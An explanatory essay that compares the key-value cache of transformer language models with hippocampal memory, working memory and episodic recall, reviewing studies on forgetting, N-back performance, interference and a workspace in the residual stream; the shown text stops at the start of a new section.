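This is attention without the softmax. To behave like a key-value store, a brain therefore doesn't need the key-value cache's separate entry for every event. But a memory this simple can't sharpen the individual matches, because the table contains only their sum.

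Suppose a person met one dog in a park and a similar dog on a beach. The value for the park is (1, 0) and the value for the beach is (0, 1). Because the dogs looked alike, their keys are close together, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The query (1, 0) returns (1, 0.8), a mixture of the park and the beach. If the dentate gyrus had moved the second key to (0, 1), the same query would have returned (1, 0), the park alone. A transformer leaves the keys where they are and separates the memories when it reads them. With the overlapping keys and an inverse temperature of 8, softmax gives the park 83 percent of the weight and the beach 17 percent.

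Gershman and colleagues support their proposal with three claims: retrieval failure limits memory more than storage loss does, keys and values have different kinds of code, and people can't recall their keys. They call the links between these claims and key-value memory speculative.

### Forgetting as failed retrieval

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity run from $10^7$ to $10^{15}$ bits, which is too wide a range to be of much use. Experiments on forgetting are more helpful. Richard Shiffrin gave people a series of word lists and, after each list, asked them to recall the one before it. How well they did depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the list that followed. If new words had pushed old ones out of storage, lengthening the later list should have made recall worse.

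Berens and colleagues taught people to associate words with locations. Over time, people more often failed to recall a location at all, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before. People also recover lost memories with better cues or repeated attempts, and amnesia after a head injury often shrinks on its own. An animal that has stopped responding to a conditioned stimulus may start again after a single reminder of the shock or food that the stimulus used to predict.

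These findings show that many forgotten memories survive, but they can't show that all do, because a memory that never comes back may be either erased or inaccessible.

A simulation by Gershman and colleagues makes the same point less convincingly. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, which it did with about 99 percent accuracy, and then trained it to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9 percent. Irie and colleagues had earlier proved that the weights of such a network equal its starting weights plus a sum over all training steps, in which each step contributes one key (the input) and one value (the error signal). When Gershman and colleagues amplified the pairs from the digit training, the network could classify digits again without retraining. But the network contains only the total, and different pairs can produce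 the same total, just as three plus seven and four plus six both make ten. Amplifying the digit pairs therefore requires a separate record of them, which the network doesn't have.

The key-value cache keeps a record of earlier tokens, so when a language model fails to use an earlier sentence in its cache, it has usually failed to retrieve the information or to pass it on to later layers.

### Separate codes for finding and for content

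Gershman and colleagues argue that evolution or learning shapes keys to be easy to tell apart and values to preserve content. Some of the evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, who lose their knowledge of what things are as parts of the temporal and frontal cortex degenerate. They can still recognise recent experiences relatively well, as one would expect if their keys were intact but most of their values were lost.

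Winocur and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock in one enclosure. A day later, the rats froze there and not in a different enclosure. After a week, they froze in both. Briefly returning them to the original enclosure restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus. On the key-value account, the reminder supplied a query specific enough to pick out the right key, which the damaged rats did not have.

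Hippocampal codes also change to suit the task. Chanales and colleagues found that as people learned overlapping routes, the codes for the shared stretch gradually became less alike, until they differed more than the codes for separate places. People who showed a stronger effect distinguished the routes better. Chickadees, which hide food in many places, are an even clearer case. Their hippocampal cells produced a distinct pattern for each of more than a hundred caches, including separate caches at the same site. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* calls these patterns "barcodes" and models them as an index.

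However, the hippocampal index probably contains some content. *Detailed Episodic Memory Depends on Concurrent Reactivation of Basic Visual Features* links accurate recognition of pictures to the joint reactivation of simple visual features in the hippocampus and the early visual cortex. The paper presents this as evidence for indexing, but a brain scan could not detect visual features in the hippocampus if hippocampal activity were only a list of addresses.

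Gershman and colleagues also trained a toy memory with two-dimensional keys and values to return the correct one of two outputs. During training, the keys of the two classes moved to opposite quadrants, where softmax separates them easily, while the values moved to the target outputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Training can thus produce different codes for keys and values. However, each key and value in the toy memory could move freely, whereas a transformer has to compute both from the same residual vector.

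### Knowing without recalling

In experiments on the feeling of knowing, researchers ask people difficult general-knowledge questions, then ask those who can't answer how likely they are to recognise the answer later. These judgments are fairly accurate. Lynne Reder found that people took less time to say whether they could answer a trivia question than to answer it. When experimenters make the words of a question more familiar, people become more confident that they know the answer, but they recall it no more often.

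Gershman and colleagues explain all this by supposing that people can sense a match between a query and a key before, or without, retrieving the value, but can never report the key itself. This would also explain why someone can see a man on the bus and be sure of having met him before, but not remember that he is the local butcher.

But a partly retrieved value could produce many of the same feelings. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often give its first letter, which is part of what they are trying to recall. The experiments on familiar questions fit the key-value account better, because in them confidence rises but recall does not improve. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is hard to test, since the same information may be in both the key and the value.

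### Whether a transformer can recover its keys

A single attention head can't recall its keys, because they affect only the weights given to the values. Dhayalkar suggests that keys can encode roles, such as the subject of a sentence, while values encode what fills them. A head that retrieves the subject of "Anna slept" might therefore return "Anna" without the information that she is the subject.

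The claim does not hold for the model as a whole. Nothing in the architecture reserves information for addressing, because many other matrices read the same residual vector as the key matrix. In GPT-2 small, each head compresses the vector's 768 numbers into a value of 64, which must lose a lot of information. But the twelve heads in a layer together produce 768 numbers, enough to preserve the entire vector if the heads read different parts of it. Information that one head uses only for matching can therefore be in another head's values, or in a later layer's. Models whose heads share keys and values have less room in each layer, but they also have many layers.

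Keys also affect the output through the strength of the match. Take a head that reads two entries with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that its output is simply the two weights. The logarithm of their ratio is

$$\log\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}=\frac{q\cdot(k_1-k_2)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each query reveals one fact about how two keys differ, so 64 linearly independent queries would reveal the whole difference between two 64-dimensional keys. Trained heads rarely produce outputs this easy to interpret, but later layers can at least detect which of two keys matched the query better.

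The feeling of knowing seems to require an absolute measure of how well anything matched, which is harder to get because softmax removes it. Scores of 3, 0 and 1 give the same weights as scores of 103, 100 and 101. A head can get around this if one token always has a score near zero. That token's weight is about 5 percent when the only other entry scores 3, and 95 percent when it scores −3, so it indicates whether the other entry matched. If its keys recorded the predicted word, such a head could detect that "bread" was unexpected without retrieving the predicted word.

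### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The cognitive map theory is another account of what the hippocampus represents. It holds that the hippocampus provides a stable representation of space, to which memories are anchored. Place cells, which are common in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in one particular location. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a regular pattern of triangles. Tanaka and McHugh (2018), in *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, argue that the cognitive map theory and the index theory are compatible.

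*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that combines a map with a memory to predict what comes next on a walk. Suppose a walker sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, and then goes west. The right prediction is the cat, although the walker has never gone west from the pig. To predict this, the network has to learn that steps north, east, south and west cancel out, because remembering past sequences isn't enough.

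The machine has a location code, $g$, and a sensory code, $x$. A learned matrix for each action turns the current location code into the next one, and training favours matrices that produce the same code whenever the walker returns to the same place. To store an observation at a location, the machine multiplies every unit of $g$ by every unit of $x$. These products are its hippocampal code, and it stores them in fast-changing connections like those of a Hopfield network. To make a prediction, it computes the next location code, uses it as a partial cue to complete the stored pattern, and reads off the sensory part.

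The matrices change slowly during training, across many environments with the same layout rules but different objects. The fast connections start over in each environment. After training on family trees, the machine could answer questions about people it had just encountered. For example, given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it identified Fran as Bob's niece.

Some location units came to resemble grid cells, and some product units resembled place cells. Place cells usually change their preferred locations when an animal enters a new environment, and neuroscientists had believed these changes were random. The machine predicts that the new locations tend to fit the firing of particular grid cells. Whittington and colleagues confirmed this in recordings of both cell types.

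### The same model as a transformer

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, showed that the machine's memory is close to attention. The dot product of two stored patterns equals the dot product of their location codes times the dot product of their sensory codes. If the cue specifies only a location, just the location codes matter. A single retrieval step, without the nonlinear function that normally follows it, then gives approximately

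$$\hat{x}_t\;\propto\;\sum_{\tau<t}(g_t\cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau$$

The current location is the query, past locations are the keys and past observations are the values. The derivation leaves extra weighting factors, which the researchers expect to become constant during training. Adding a softmax gives ordinary attention.

They then trained a transformer on the walking task, with three changes to the usual design. Queries and keys come only from the position codes, through one shared matrix, while values come only from the observations. The current position code serves as the query, and the memory contains only earlier steps. Most importantly, the position codes are no longer a fixed series. A learned recurrent network produces each code from the previous one and the action taken:

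$$e_{t+1}=\sigma(e_t W_a)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_a$ is the matrix for action $a$. On the walk past the cat, the fifth position code matches the first, so attention retrieves the cat. In GPT-2 small, the fifth position has its own vector regardless of where a walker would be.

After training, some units in the position codes were active at regularly spaced points, like grid cells, and others were active in parallel stripes, like the band cells of the entorhinal cortex. The softmax weights behaved like place cells. Each was high in one area of an environment and in an unrelated area of a new one. The similarity to place cells is less surprising, because each weight belongs to one stored memory, whose key is a location. The transformer learned faster than the original machine. The researchers stopped training it after 20,000 updates, while the original needed up to 50,000,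 though they don't claim that the comparison was fair.

The grid-like units were in the recurrent position codes, which language models lack. The memory also stored each combination of place and observation only once, and it adjusted the softmax to the number of memories. So the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model resembles the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues base their case on the mathematical relationship rather than the similar-looking cells. They suggest that grammar could play the role in language that spatial layout plays here.

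An ordinary transformer can still learn a map. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer model in the style of GPT-2 to find rewards in unfamiliar grids and branching mazes, using a record of earlier exploration. In the grids, they could read an approximate position and the direction of the goal from the vectors at the remembered steps. The model also took shortcuts there in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices.

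In the mazes, only 6 of 127 locations required a left or right turn. By the last layer, the vectors at the remembered steps indicated whether each step lay on the path to the reward. The model could choose correctly by reading only the entries that involved its current location. Its decision used a result already worked out among the stored steps, so cached states can contain conclusions as well as a record of the input.

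### Vector-HaSH and fixed keys

*Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to keys. In its model, Vector-HaSH, grid cells and fixed random connections create many stable states in advance. The model stores an experience by attaching it to one of these states, which serves as its address. During recall, it moves a noisy cue to the nearest address and then reconstructs the sensory content from it.

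Vector-HaSH's addresses don't depend on the experiences, so similar events can get very different keys. In a transformer, by contrast, tokens with similar residual vectors get similar keys. Many memory models fail abruptly once they contain too many items, but Vector-HaSH loses detail gradually, as people do. According to Gershman and colleagues, it outperforms a network trained specifically to reconstruct its inputs. This counts against the assumption that learned keys must be better.

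### Which differences matter

A transformer stores every token in every layer, however trivial. The hippocampus uses few cells for each memory and seems to be selective about what it stores. A model by Tyulmankov and colleagues writes a memory only when a global signal, perhaps a chemical such as dopamine, is present, and it reuses the slot that has been idle longest. Reusing slots is hard to reconcile with the idea that stored memories last forever. Selectivity matters for retrieval because repetition alone can crowd out an item that appeared once. Ten entries with identical keys together get ten times the weight of one such entry, so Whittington and colleagues left out duplicates.

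Attention also compares each query with every key available to it. Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*, say that brains probably don't do this, and describe a search that narrows through nested groups of memories. The difference mostly affects how much computation retrieval takes, but a narrowing search can also miss a memory that a full comparison would have found.

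Hippocampal cells that were active together during an experience become active again during sleep and rest. Neuroscientists call this replay. A transformer does nothing between tokens, but it can combine stored items while processing tokens, as the maze model did. That model's decisions drew mainly on memories near its current location and its goal, and Fang and Rajan note that hippocampal replay shows a similar bias. The lack of replay is therefore not a decisive difference for use within one conversation.

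The lack of consolidation is more serious. On the standard theory, memories gradually move to the cortex until recall no longer requires the hippocampus. On multiple trace theory, the hippocampus remains involved, and recalling an old memory recruits new groups of hippocampal cells, as *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* explains. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* rejects the idea that memories are copied and argues that repeated recall gradually turns episodes into general knowledge. The evidence is mixed. *Competitive Trace Theory* reviews an experiment in which Goshen and colleagues blocked recall of memories several weeks old by briefly switching off CA1 cells. A longer shutdown did not block recall, perhaps because other areas had time to compensate.

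In all these theories, the hippocampus contributes to lasting knowledge. In an ordinary language model, nothing passes from the cache to the weights, and the cached states are lost when the conversation ends. The cache can therefore resemble the hippocampus only in how it retrieves recent events.

Recall can also change a memory. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues played rats a tone they had learned to fear, then injected the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The rats later showed much less fear of the tone. The drug had no such effect when the rats had not been reminded of the tone before the injection. Many researchers conclude that recall makes a memory temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process they call reconsolidation. Gershman and colleagues point out that memories sometimes return after treatment with such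 drugs, so the drug may have blocked access to the memory instead of erasing it.

Reading a cached state never changes it, but the token that reads it writes new entries. These may contain what it retrieved along with a mistaken interpretation, and later tokens can read them instead of the originals. This is closer to multiple trace theory than to reconsolidation, because each act of recall adds a record and leaves the old one in place. The continued presence of the original matters a great deal for what a model can recover of its earlier processing.

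### Which part of the brain to compare

Researchers who compare language models with brains disagree about what corresponds to the hippocampus. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) assigns that role to the whole transformer and argues that working memory needs a separate module. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the weights with the cortex and external databases with the hippocampus, and they cite work that classifies the key-value cache as short-term memory.

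Whittington and colleagues note that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech. If the brain does anything like attention when it follows a sentence, it can apparently do so without the hippocampus, and the researchers suggest that short-term memory cells in the cortex would be enough.

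## Working memory and the cached states

People who cannot form new memories of events can usually still repeat a phone number, which is one reason psychologists treat working memory as a separate system. On the working-memory reading, a language model's cached states are its equivalent of this system. Whether the comparison holds depends on what working memory involves besides temporary storage.

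### Three theories

Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known theory of working memory in 1974. It has two short-term stores, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial information, and a central executive that directs attention and works on their contents. Sounds fade from their store within seconds unless the person rehearses them. Someone multiplying 23 by 4 in her head might silently repeat the numbers while the executive carries out the steps. Baddeley later added another store, the episodic buffer, which combines material from the other two with material from long-term memory.

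In Nelson Cowan's theory, working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory, not a set of separate short-term stores. A focus of attention within it holds only about four items. A person can quickly bring other active items into the focus, but otherwise they fade or suffer interference.

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain keeps such items. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and others found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that keep firing while a monkey remembers a location, which suggests that the firing itself maintains the memory. According to activity-silent accounts, brief changes in the connections between neurons can hold an item while the neurons are quiet, and a cue reactivates them.

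These theories suggest four criteria for working memory. Its capacity is small, and its contents fade without some form of upkeep. The person can manipulate the contents and has some control over what enters and leaves.

### Measuring the cache against the criteria

The cache fits the first criterion poorly because it holds far too much. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard memory tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All six could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven, and the researchers found no upper limit. But the tests aren't equivalent, because the digits remain in the model's cache while it answers, which makes its task closer to copying a list from a sheet of paper.

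Cached states also need no upkeep. They resemble activity-silent storage in that an entry does nothing until a query matches it, but an entry doesn't weaken with time as a temporary change in a synapse does. The residual stream, however, starts afresh at each token, so a model that uses an earlier item at ten successive tokens must retrieve it from the cache ten times.

Cache entries never change, so the model has to manipulate information in the residual stream. Performance suffers when a task requires such manipulation. When de Langis and colleagues asked models to repeat 15 digits in reverse order, accuracy ranged from zero for Qwen2-7B to 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. People typically manage about five digits in reverse, so the better models still did much better than people.

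The cache differs most from working memory in control, because it stores everything and a model can select only when it reads. De Langis and colleagues also tested the models on a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning. People usually get 70 to 80 percent right. All the models did much worse, even though some prompts told them to ignore everything except the most recent messages.

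The cached states therefore share working memory's purpose and short life but not its other features. Yet de Langis and colleagues found that models performed only about as well as people on one classic test, even though these differences suggest that models should have none of the limits that psychologists attribute to a small store.

### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters B, F, K, B, the right answer at the last letter is no, because the letter two places earlier was F. The first B is a lure, a letter that repeats the current one at the wrong distance. People get worse as N grows, and they are especially likely to answer "match" when a lure is close to the correct position.

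*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the task, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters, and each prompt began with an instruction and three solved examples. The correct answers to earlier letters stayed in the text, so one mistake could not cause another.

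Gong measured performance by sensitivity, written $d'$, which separates the ability to recognise matches from a general tendency to say "match":

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of matches that the model labels as matches, $F$ is the proportion of non-matches that it labels as matches, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If $H$ is 84 percent and $F$ is 16 percent, $d'$ is about 2. A model that outputs "match" equally often for matches and non-matches has a $d'$ of zero.

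The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the models typically answered "match" to 79 percent of the lures one place away from the correct position, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches.

Such results might only mean that the models misunderstood the task. Hu and Lewis raised this objection to earlier N-back studies in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* According to Gong, they found that weaker models drift toward an easier version of the task. Gong therefore checked which distance best explained each model's answers. The best-fitting distance differed from the requested one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or above. Misunderstanding may explain some of the worst scores, but not the decline as a whole.

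### Finding an item and reading it out

The cache still holds every letter when a model makes these mistakes, so the failure must occur when the model retrieves or uses a letter. Gong and Zhang suggested in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) that attention is the bottleneck. On this precision account, softmax can't concentrate enough weight on the letter N places back, so some of the weight goes to neighbouring letters and the model retrieves the wrong one.

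Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, favoured a different explanation, interference between items. They found that pretrained models represent several items in an entangled form and must suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one, rather than simply copying it from the context. Errors were biased toward recent items, and performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the stimuli. On this account, a model can find the right item and still answer wrongly because other items interfere with its decision.

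To test the two accounts against each other, Gong first identified which attention heads matter. Gong ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the letter N places back, then copied one head's output from the first run into the second to measure how much of the first answer that head could restore. At N = 2, the most important head restored between 16 and 73 percent of the difference, depending on the model.

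Gong then looked at trials where a model missed a true match. If imprecise attention caused these misses, the five most important heads should have been attending to the wrong place. They were on only 16 percent of misses at N = 2, 7 percent at N = 3 and 8 percent at N = 4. On the other misses, the heads attended to the right letter, but either their combined output already favoured the wrong answer, or it favoured the right one and later layers did not preserve this.

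The pattern was the opposite for lures. When a model wrongly called a lure a match, it attended more to a neighbouring position than to the correct one on 91 to 96 percent of trials. Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, which on these trials was at the lure. This is plausible, but it means the attention weights alone support the interference account only for misses.

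The evidence about lures comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. Gong trained them to distinguish matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. At N = 2, the best probe ranked a match above a lure almost every time, while the model's own preference did so 63 percent of the time. The probe also identified 95 percent of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. So the model had computed whether the matching letter was at the right distance, but this information had little effect on its answer.

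A probe can find information that does not affect a model's behaviour, so Gong also changed the models' internal processing. The table gives the median change in $d'$ for N = 2 to 4.

| Change to the model | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Remove trial-specific output of the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
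| Remove half the letter information from all earlier items except the correct one | +0.60 |
| Remove an equally large random part of the vectors instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter information from the correct item | −1.54 |

Gong averaged the residual vectors for each of the 20 letters and found the directions in which these averages differed. Halving the distractors' components in those directions weakened the information about which letters they were but left their positions intact. False alarms fell from 20–30 percent to about 10 percent, and the models recognised true matches about as often as before. In Qwen2.5-14B, $d'$ at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its score at N = 2 without this change.

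A simple model of the decision shows why this should help:

$$d'(a)=\frac{S+(1-a)\,b}{\sqrt{(1-a)^2\sigma_D^2+\sigma_z^2}}$$

Here $S$ is the strength of the correct signal, $b$ is the average push from distractors, $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance they add, $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance from other sources, and $a$ is the fraction of distractor information removed. Lures push non-matches toward "match", so $b$ is negative. If $S$ is 2, $b$ is −0.5 and both variances are 1, $d'$ rises from 1.06 to 1.57 when half the distractor information is removed, and to 2 when all of it is. Sharpening one head removes only the distractor information that passes through that head, and many other heads also let some through. In the experiments, removing all the distractor information produced a gain of 0.46, which was smaller than the gain from removing half. Gong acknowledges that the equation doesn't explain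 this.

The difference in results between the two interventions is weaker evidence than it appears. Sharpening strengthens whatever preference a head already has, so on a lure trial it would direct even more attention to the lure. Blurring the distractors changes their keys as well as their values, so some of the improvement may come from heads that no longer match the lure. The experimenter also has to know which item is correct to avoid blurring it. The results are strong evidence against the idea that attention is merely too diffuse, but they don't show that finding an item and reading it out are cleanly separate steps.

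### A limit that comes from training

Small transformers trained only on the N-back task show that the architecture doesn't impose this limit. Gong's one-layer models without a residual stream did get worse as N increased, from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Such a model outputs a weighted average of letter values. If the attention weights are fixed, no linear readout of that average can test whether two letters are the same, so the model can only detect a match through changes in those weights.

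Adding a second layer and a residual stream eliminated the decline, and $d'$ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. The first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. Xiong and colleagues likewise trained a two-layer transformer to solve working memory tasks perfectly. Pretrained language models have many more layers, so their difficulty must come from what they learned, not from a lack of access to earlier letters.

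### Old values that intrude

Interference is the failure to retrieve one item because similar items compete with it. It is proactive if the competing items came earlier and retroactive if they came later. A nurse who has recorded blood pressures of 120, 128 and 125 would show proactive interference if she gave 120 as the current reading, and retroactive interference if she gave 125 as the first.

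*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested proactive interference in a wide range of models. A typical prompt listed 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, and repeatedly assigned new words to them in shuffled order. At the end, the model had to give the latest word for each category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Many of the wrong answers were words that later updates had replaced. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the prompt length constant, so longer text alone did not explain the decline.

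Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier words helped only slightly. Wang and Sun contrast this with human experiments, in which interference does little further harm after a certain point, perhaps because people detach outdated items from the cue before learning new ones. A transformer can't detach a cached value from its key. It could learn to give outdated entries little weight, or to write new entries that mark them as outdated, but these models evidently didn't do either reliably.

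Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared both kinds of interference in 39 models by giving them identical sequences and asking for either the first or the latest word in each category. With 3 words per category, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both questions. With 300 words, it was 25 percent for the first word and 3 percent for the latest. Over the whole range, every model did better on the first word than on the latest, so proactive interference was stronger.

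In comparable human experiments, retroactive interference is usually stronger than proactive interference, although Chattaraj and Raj note that the result depends on the design and on how well people learned the earlier material. They suggest that causal attention favours early tokens because more later tokens can attend to them, but they did not examine attention to test this explanation. A bias toward early tokens also can't be a general rule for transformers, since the N-back errors were biased toward recent items.

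Chattaraj and Raj propose that proactive interference arises at retrieval, while in retroactive interference new information partly overwrites the old. Their main evidence is that model size predicted resistance to retroactive interference but not to proactive interference. But many of the sizes are estimates, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano as all having 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun found that larger models did resist proactive interference better.

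A more basic problem with the overwriting explanation is that the cached entries for the first word are still intact. In a transformer, both kinds of interference must therefore arise from what the model reads from the cache and how it uses that information.

Some of the failures may not be caused by interference. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score for recalling first words and one of the lowest for recalling latest words. Its latest-word score was 22 out of a possible 188, about what a model would get if it were always right with 3 words per category and always wrong with 10 or more. Interference could in principle cause such a sudden drop, but so could misreading the question.

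### Similar errors from different stores

These errors are weak evidence that people and language models share a memory mechanism, because networks that work in quite different ways can produce the same decline. Gong's one-layer models got worse as N increased because of how their attention weights responded to matching letters, while the pretrained models got worse because of interference at readout. Gong also trained a state-space model, which compresses the past into a state of fixed size instead of keeping an entry for each token, and it got worse as N increased too.

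In some theories of human working memory, including Klaus Oberauer's, items are available but compete when a person tries to use them. Gong argues that the models fit these theories, and a model's lure errors do look like failures to select the right item. But in people, items may also fade or drop out of memory, and an experimenter who sees only the answers can't easily distinguish these causes. In a transformer, the experimenter knows that the cached entries remain.

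The more cautious conclusion is that people and models both have to use one item without confusing it with similar ones. Human working memory is therefore a useful source of tests for models, but this shared problem does not make the cache a working memory. The limits Gong found are in how the model processes what it reads.

### A small workspace in the residual stream

Perhaps, then, researchers should look for working memory in the residual stream and treat the cache as the larger store it draws on. The most detailed evidence for something of this kind comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. The paper starts from global workspace theory, according to which the brain does most of its processing in separate systems and makes only a small selection of information available to all of them at once.

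To look for such a selection in Claude models, they developed a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Combining this matrix with the one that produces the model's output scores gives a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. When the vector points strongly in the "spider" direction, the model's state tends, on average, to make it say "spider" now or later. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of vectors built from a few such directions.

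This workspace meets the small-capacity criterion much better than the cache does. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were active at a time, and they accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the residual stream. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were detectable at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. These numbers don't translate directly into a memory span. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list of 80 became detectable after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate words.

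The workspace also supports manipulation. Given the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42 and then 49 in later layers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" without writing it, and its answer changed from 8 to 6 when the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". In the most severe version of the experiment, removing the ten strongest directions at each token reduced accuracy on such two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify text and extract answers from a passage. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the written text held the intermediate results.

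The model has partial control over the contents of the workspace. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the workspace, although the sentence didn't mention fruit. A topic appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. People who try not to think of a white bear show a similar effect.

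The workspace depends on the cache to maintain its contents from one token to the next. If "orange" stays in the workspace while the model copies a whole sentence, then at each new token the model must either compute it again from the instruction or retrieve it from states cached during the copying. The researchers identified a small group of attention heads that carry workspace contents between tokens especially well. When they switched these heads off, 67 percent of the top 25 words in the workspace remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads. Researchers use secret-number and hangman games to test whether a model can keep an unspoken choice for longer.

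The definition of the workspace involves the cache. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens, but only those that pass through the cached keys and values. The workspace and the cache are therefore not separate, competing candidates for working memory. Anthropic's researchers argue that attention frees the workspace from having to maintain its contents, and they compare this with activity-silent storage.

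Cowan's theory fits this arrangement better than Baddeley's. The workspace resembles the focus of attention, and the cached states resemble the larger set of items that a person can quickly bring into focus. But Cowan's active items fade, and they are part of long-term memory, whereas a model's long-term knowledge is in its weights. *J-Space* (2026) summarises a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who accept that the workspace makes information available for flexible use, but point out that Claude lacks the self-sustaining activity of a brain and that its access to past tokens gives it a very different relation to time.

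The evidence for the workspace also has an important gap, because the Jacobian lens detects which concepts are present but not how they relate. It also covers mainly concepts that a single token can name. In the N-back task, a model has to know which letter was at which position, and a list of active letters wouldn't contain that information. The lens therefore can't yet show whether the workspace combines letters with positions, as human working memory must for the same task.

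Still, the workspace experiments suggest a possible reason why a model might contain information about where a letter was and not use it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right length without any sign of a character count in its workspace. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the answer. The position of an N-back lure might similarly be present in the residual stream but outside the workspace when the model decides, though Gong's experiments don't test this. If so, a larger cache wouldn't help, because the model already has the information but doesn't bring it into the small part of its processing that determines the answer.

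## Episodic recall and the cached states

A cache entry can be compared to an episodic memory because it belongs to one position in one text, much as a memory of an evening in a restaurant belongs to that evening. How well the comparison holds depends on the definition of episodic memory, which has changed.

### What Tulving meant by episodic memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the concept of episodic memory in 1972 to separate memory for events from general knowledge. An episodic memory contains what happened, where and when. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) explained that he had based the original definition on the materials and tasks in memory experiments, such as remembering that "cat" was on this morning's list. He had since redefined it in terms of the self, subjective time and what he called autonoetic consciousness, a person's awareness of having lived through the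 event. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving describe this awareness as a kind of mental time travel and consider it the defining feature of episodic retrieval.

*Memory Traces* (Chauvet, 2024) recounts the case of the amnesic patient K.C., which shows why Tulving thought episodic memory required more than correct information about the past. After an accident, K.C. kept much of his general knowledge, including facts about himself, but he couldn't recollect a single event he had experienced. Similarly, most people know when and where they were born but don't remember being born.

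The revised concept combines functional and experiential criteria. Functionally, a system must be able to retrieve the content of one particular event rather than a similar one, along with something of its setting and its place among other events. Many philosophers add that the event itself must have left the trace that leads to its recall. The experiential criterion is the sense of having been there. Some philosophers reject this requirement and treat the feeling as something that often accompanies retrieval and needs its own explanation. The "when" need not be a stored date, because people rarely store one. They usually work out when an event happened from who was present and what else happened around the same time.

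In people, the functional and experiential sides tend to go together. According to *Explicit Sequence Memory in Recall of Temporally-structured Episodes*, when people recall words in clusters, grouping those they studied close together, they are more confident, remember the order of those words better, and more often say they recollect the words rather than just find them familiar. A psychologist can therefore take good memory for order as a hint that a person is reliving something. Nobody has established a similar link for language models, so experiments on what they retrieve can support only the functional half of the comparison.

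### One event among similar ones

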